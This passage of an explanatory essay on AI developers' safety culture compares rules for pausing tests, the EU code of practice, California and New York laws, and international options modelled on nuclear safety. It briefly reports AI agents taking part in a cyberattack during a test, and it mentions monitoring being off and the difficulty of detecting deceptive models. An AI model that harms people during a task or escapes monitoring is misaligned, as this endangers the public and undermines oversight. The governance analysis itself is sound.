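This is a good argument against buying a ready-made safety culture, but rules can still help. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training makes work substantially safer. They also stress that an organisation has to decide in advance which concerns will stop the work, so that staff don't have to argue the case each time. A rule can set this out. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff pause a test after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. An on-call engineer who follows it doesn't have to be brave, and after she has stopped ten tests without being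 punished, stopping another may feel normal.

The reactors that had sent WANO no reports were all reporting within a few years, which is modest evidence that habits can change this way. But WANO's target was only one report per reactor per year, and reluctant operators could have met it by reporting something trivial.

Engineers can also build a rule into the equipment. Kroll and colleagues quote a principle from 1915, when factory owners blamed workers for injuries: a machine shouldn't run until the worker has taken every action essential to safety. An AI developer could similarly make it impossible to start a test of a dangerous agent while the monitoring software is off. That would have closed one of the gaps in OpenAI's tests, whatever its staff believed about safety.

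### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to legally requiring a good safety culture. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice gives developers one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits them to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach".

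The code lists seven examples of signs of a healthy risk culture. They include that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, that staff actively use internal reporting channels, that the company acts on their reports, and that it doesn't retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities. These signs are sensible, but they are only examples, so a company that never surveys its staff hasn't necessarily broken its commitment.

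Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on these models on 2 August 2026. Inspectors would find it hard to prove that a company's safety culture is unhealthy, but they could more easily check whether it follows another part of the code, which says that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products.

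California and New York have no comparable provision on culture. Their laws regulate some of the behaviour that a good culture would produce:

| | EU code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
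| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, as an example of healthy culture | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | Left to the state's general labour law |

California's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer from another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, even though accidents often begin with something the safety team didn't see.

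A careless company that is slow to notice its own accidents gets more time to report them if the deadline depends on when it notices. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cyberattack, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. If the code had applied to that test, the deadline would have been 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack.

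The code also sets no such deadline for near misses. Under the code, companies should include any relevant pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident, and should update a model's safety report if a near miss undermines it. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June might therefore have stayed inside the company until after the attack.

### Changing habits in another country

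A government can't order a foreign company to listen to its junior engineers, but it has several ways to influence how that company works:

| Approach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Share safety techniques with foreign developers | Some techniques also help to build dangerous abilities |
| Regulate at home while the other country does the same | Neither government can make the other act |
| Send inspectors under a treaty | Governments don't want foreigners judging their laboratories |
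| Set conditions on imported systems | A small market has little bargaining power |

Rivals have shared safety techniques before. During the Cold War, American officials publicly described electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied this and later cases of nuclear safety assistance, argues that complex techniques are harder to share than simple ones, because engineers from both sides have to work closely together and may reveal secrets. An AI company could publish a rule about when to stop a test, but teaching a rival to detect a deceptive model might require access to the model.

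Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes limited sharing of this kind as part of what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Because testing whether a model can design a new pathogen is close to working out how to make it do so, he would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

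Most of Sheehan's plan depends on what each country does at home. The United States and China would each regulate their own developers out of self-interest. They would explain what they were doing through the official dialogue they agreed to set up after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. But officials who have thought hard about a danger can usually answer detailed questions about it, so each side would learn which risks the other understands. The talks might also weaken each side's assumption that the other is racing ahead without any safeguards.

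This is the most practical of the four approaches, and probably the weakest if a government doesn't want to act. Chinese officials could describe an excellent testing system to the Americans while a local official hid an accident report, and American officials could do the same while a company ignored its alerts. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough.

A treaty could go further. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose one that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and governance, and could pause development if the risk was too high. The governance audits could include safety culture. The institutes would still have to decide when to pause development, and Scholefield and colleagues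 acknowledge that tests of AI models are too immature to certify that a model is safe.

The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging. From 1960 the IAEA could sign agreements that allowed it to send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted. Washington found that, by 1997, the IAEA had never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it replaced "inspections" in its rules with "safety missions". Yet many of the same governments let IAEA inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons, so they seem more willing to have foreigners track nuclear material than judge how well a plant is run.

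Governments did accept the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Under it, they review each other's written reports. In a survey by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 30 of 32 respondents called this process at least somewhat effective in getting countries to describe and acknowledge their problems. The survey only measured opinions about the reports, but an AI treaty might have to start with a similar review process.

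A country can set safety conditions on imported AI systems without the consent of the developer's government. The EU already does this through its AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Developers that follow the Act's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale, including any available reports by outside evaluators. Other countries could ask for a record of past incidents and near misses, or for proof that staff use the company's reporting channel. Such conditions could make a poor safety record expensive for AI developers, as insurance premiums do for American nuclear plants.

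A small country can't easily impose safety conditions on an AI developer alone. Suppose that meeting the conditions would cost the developer $20 million a year, and that it earns $5 million a year in that country. The developer will probably leave, and the country will lose a useful product. If ten such countries agree on the same conditions, the developer would lose $50 million a year by leaving them all, so it has a good reason to comply.

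Even a large group of importing countries would have trouble influencing the developers of open-weight models, because people can download the models without the developer selling anything there. Governments can still regulate local users, but that does little to make the developer test its next model more carefully.
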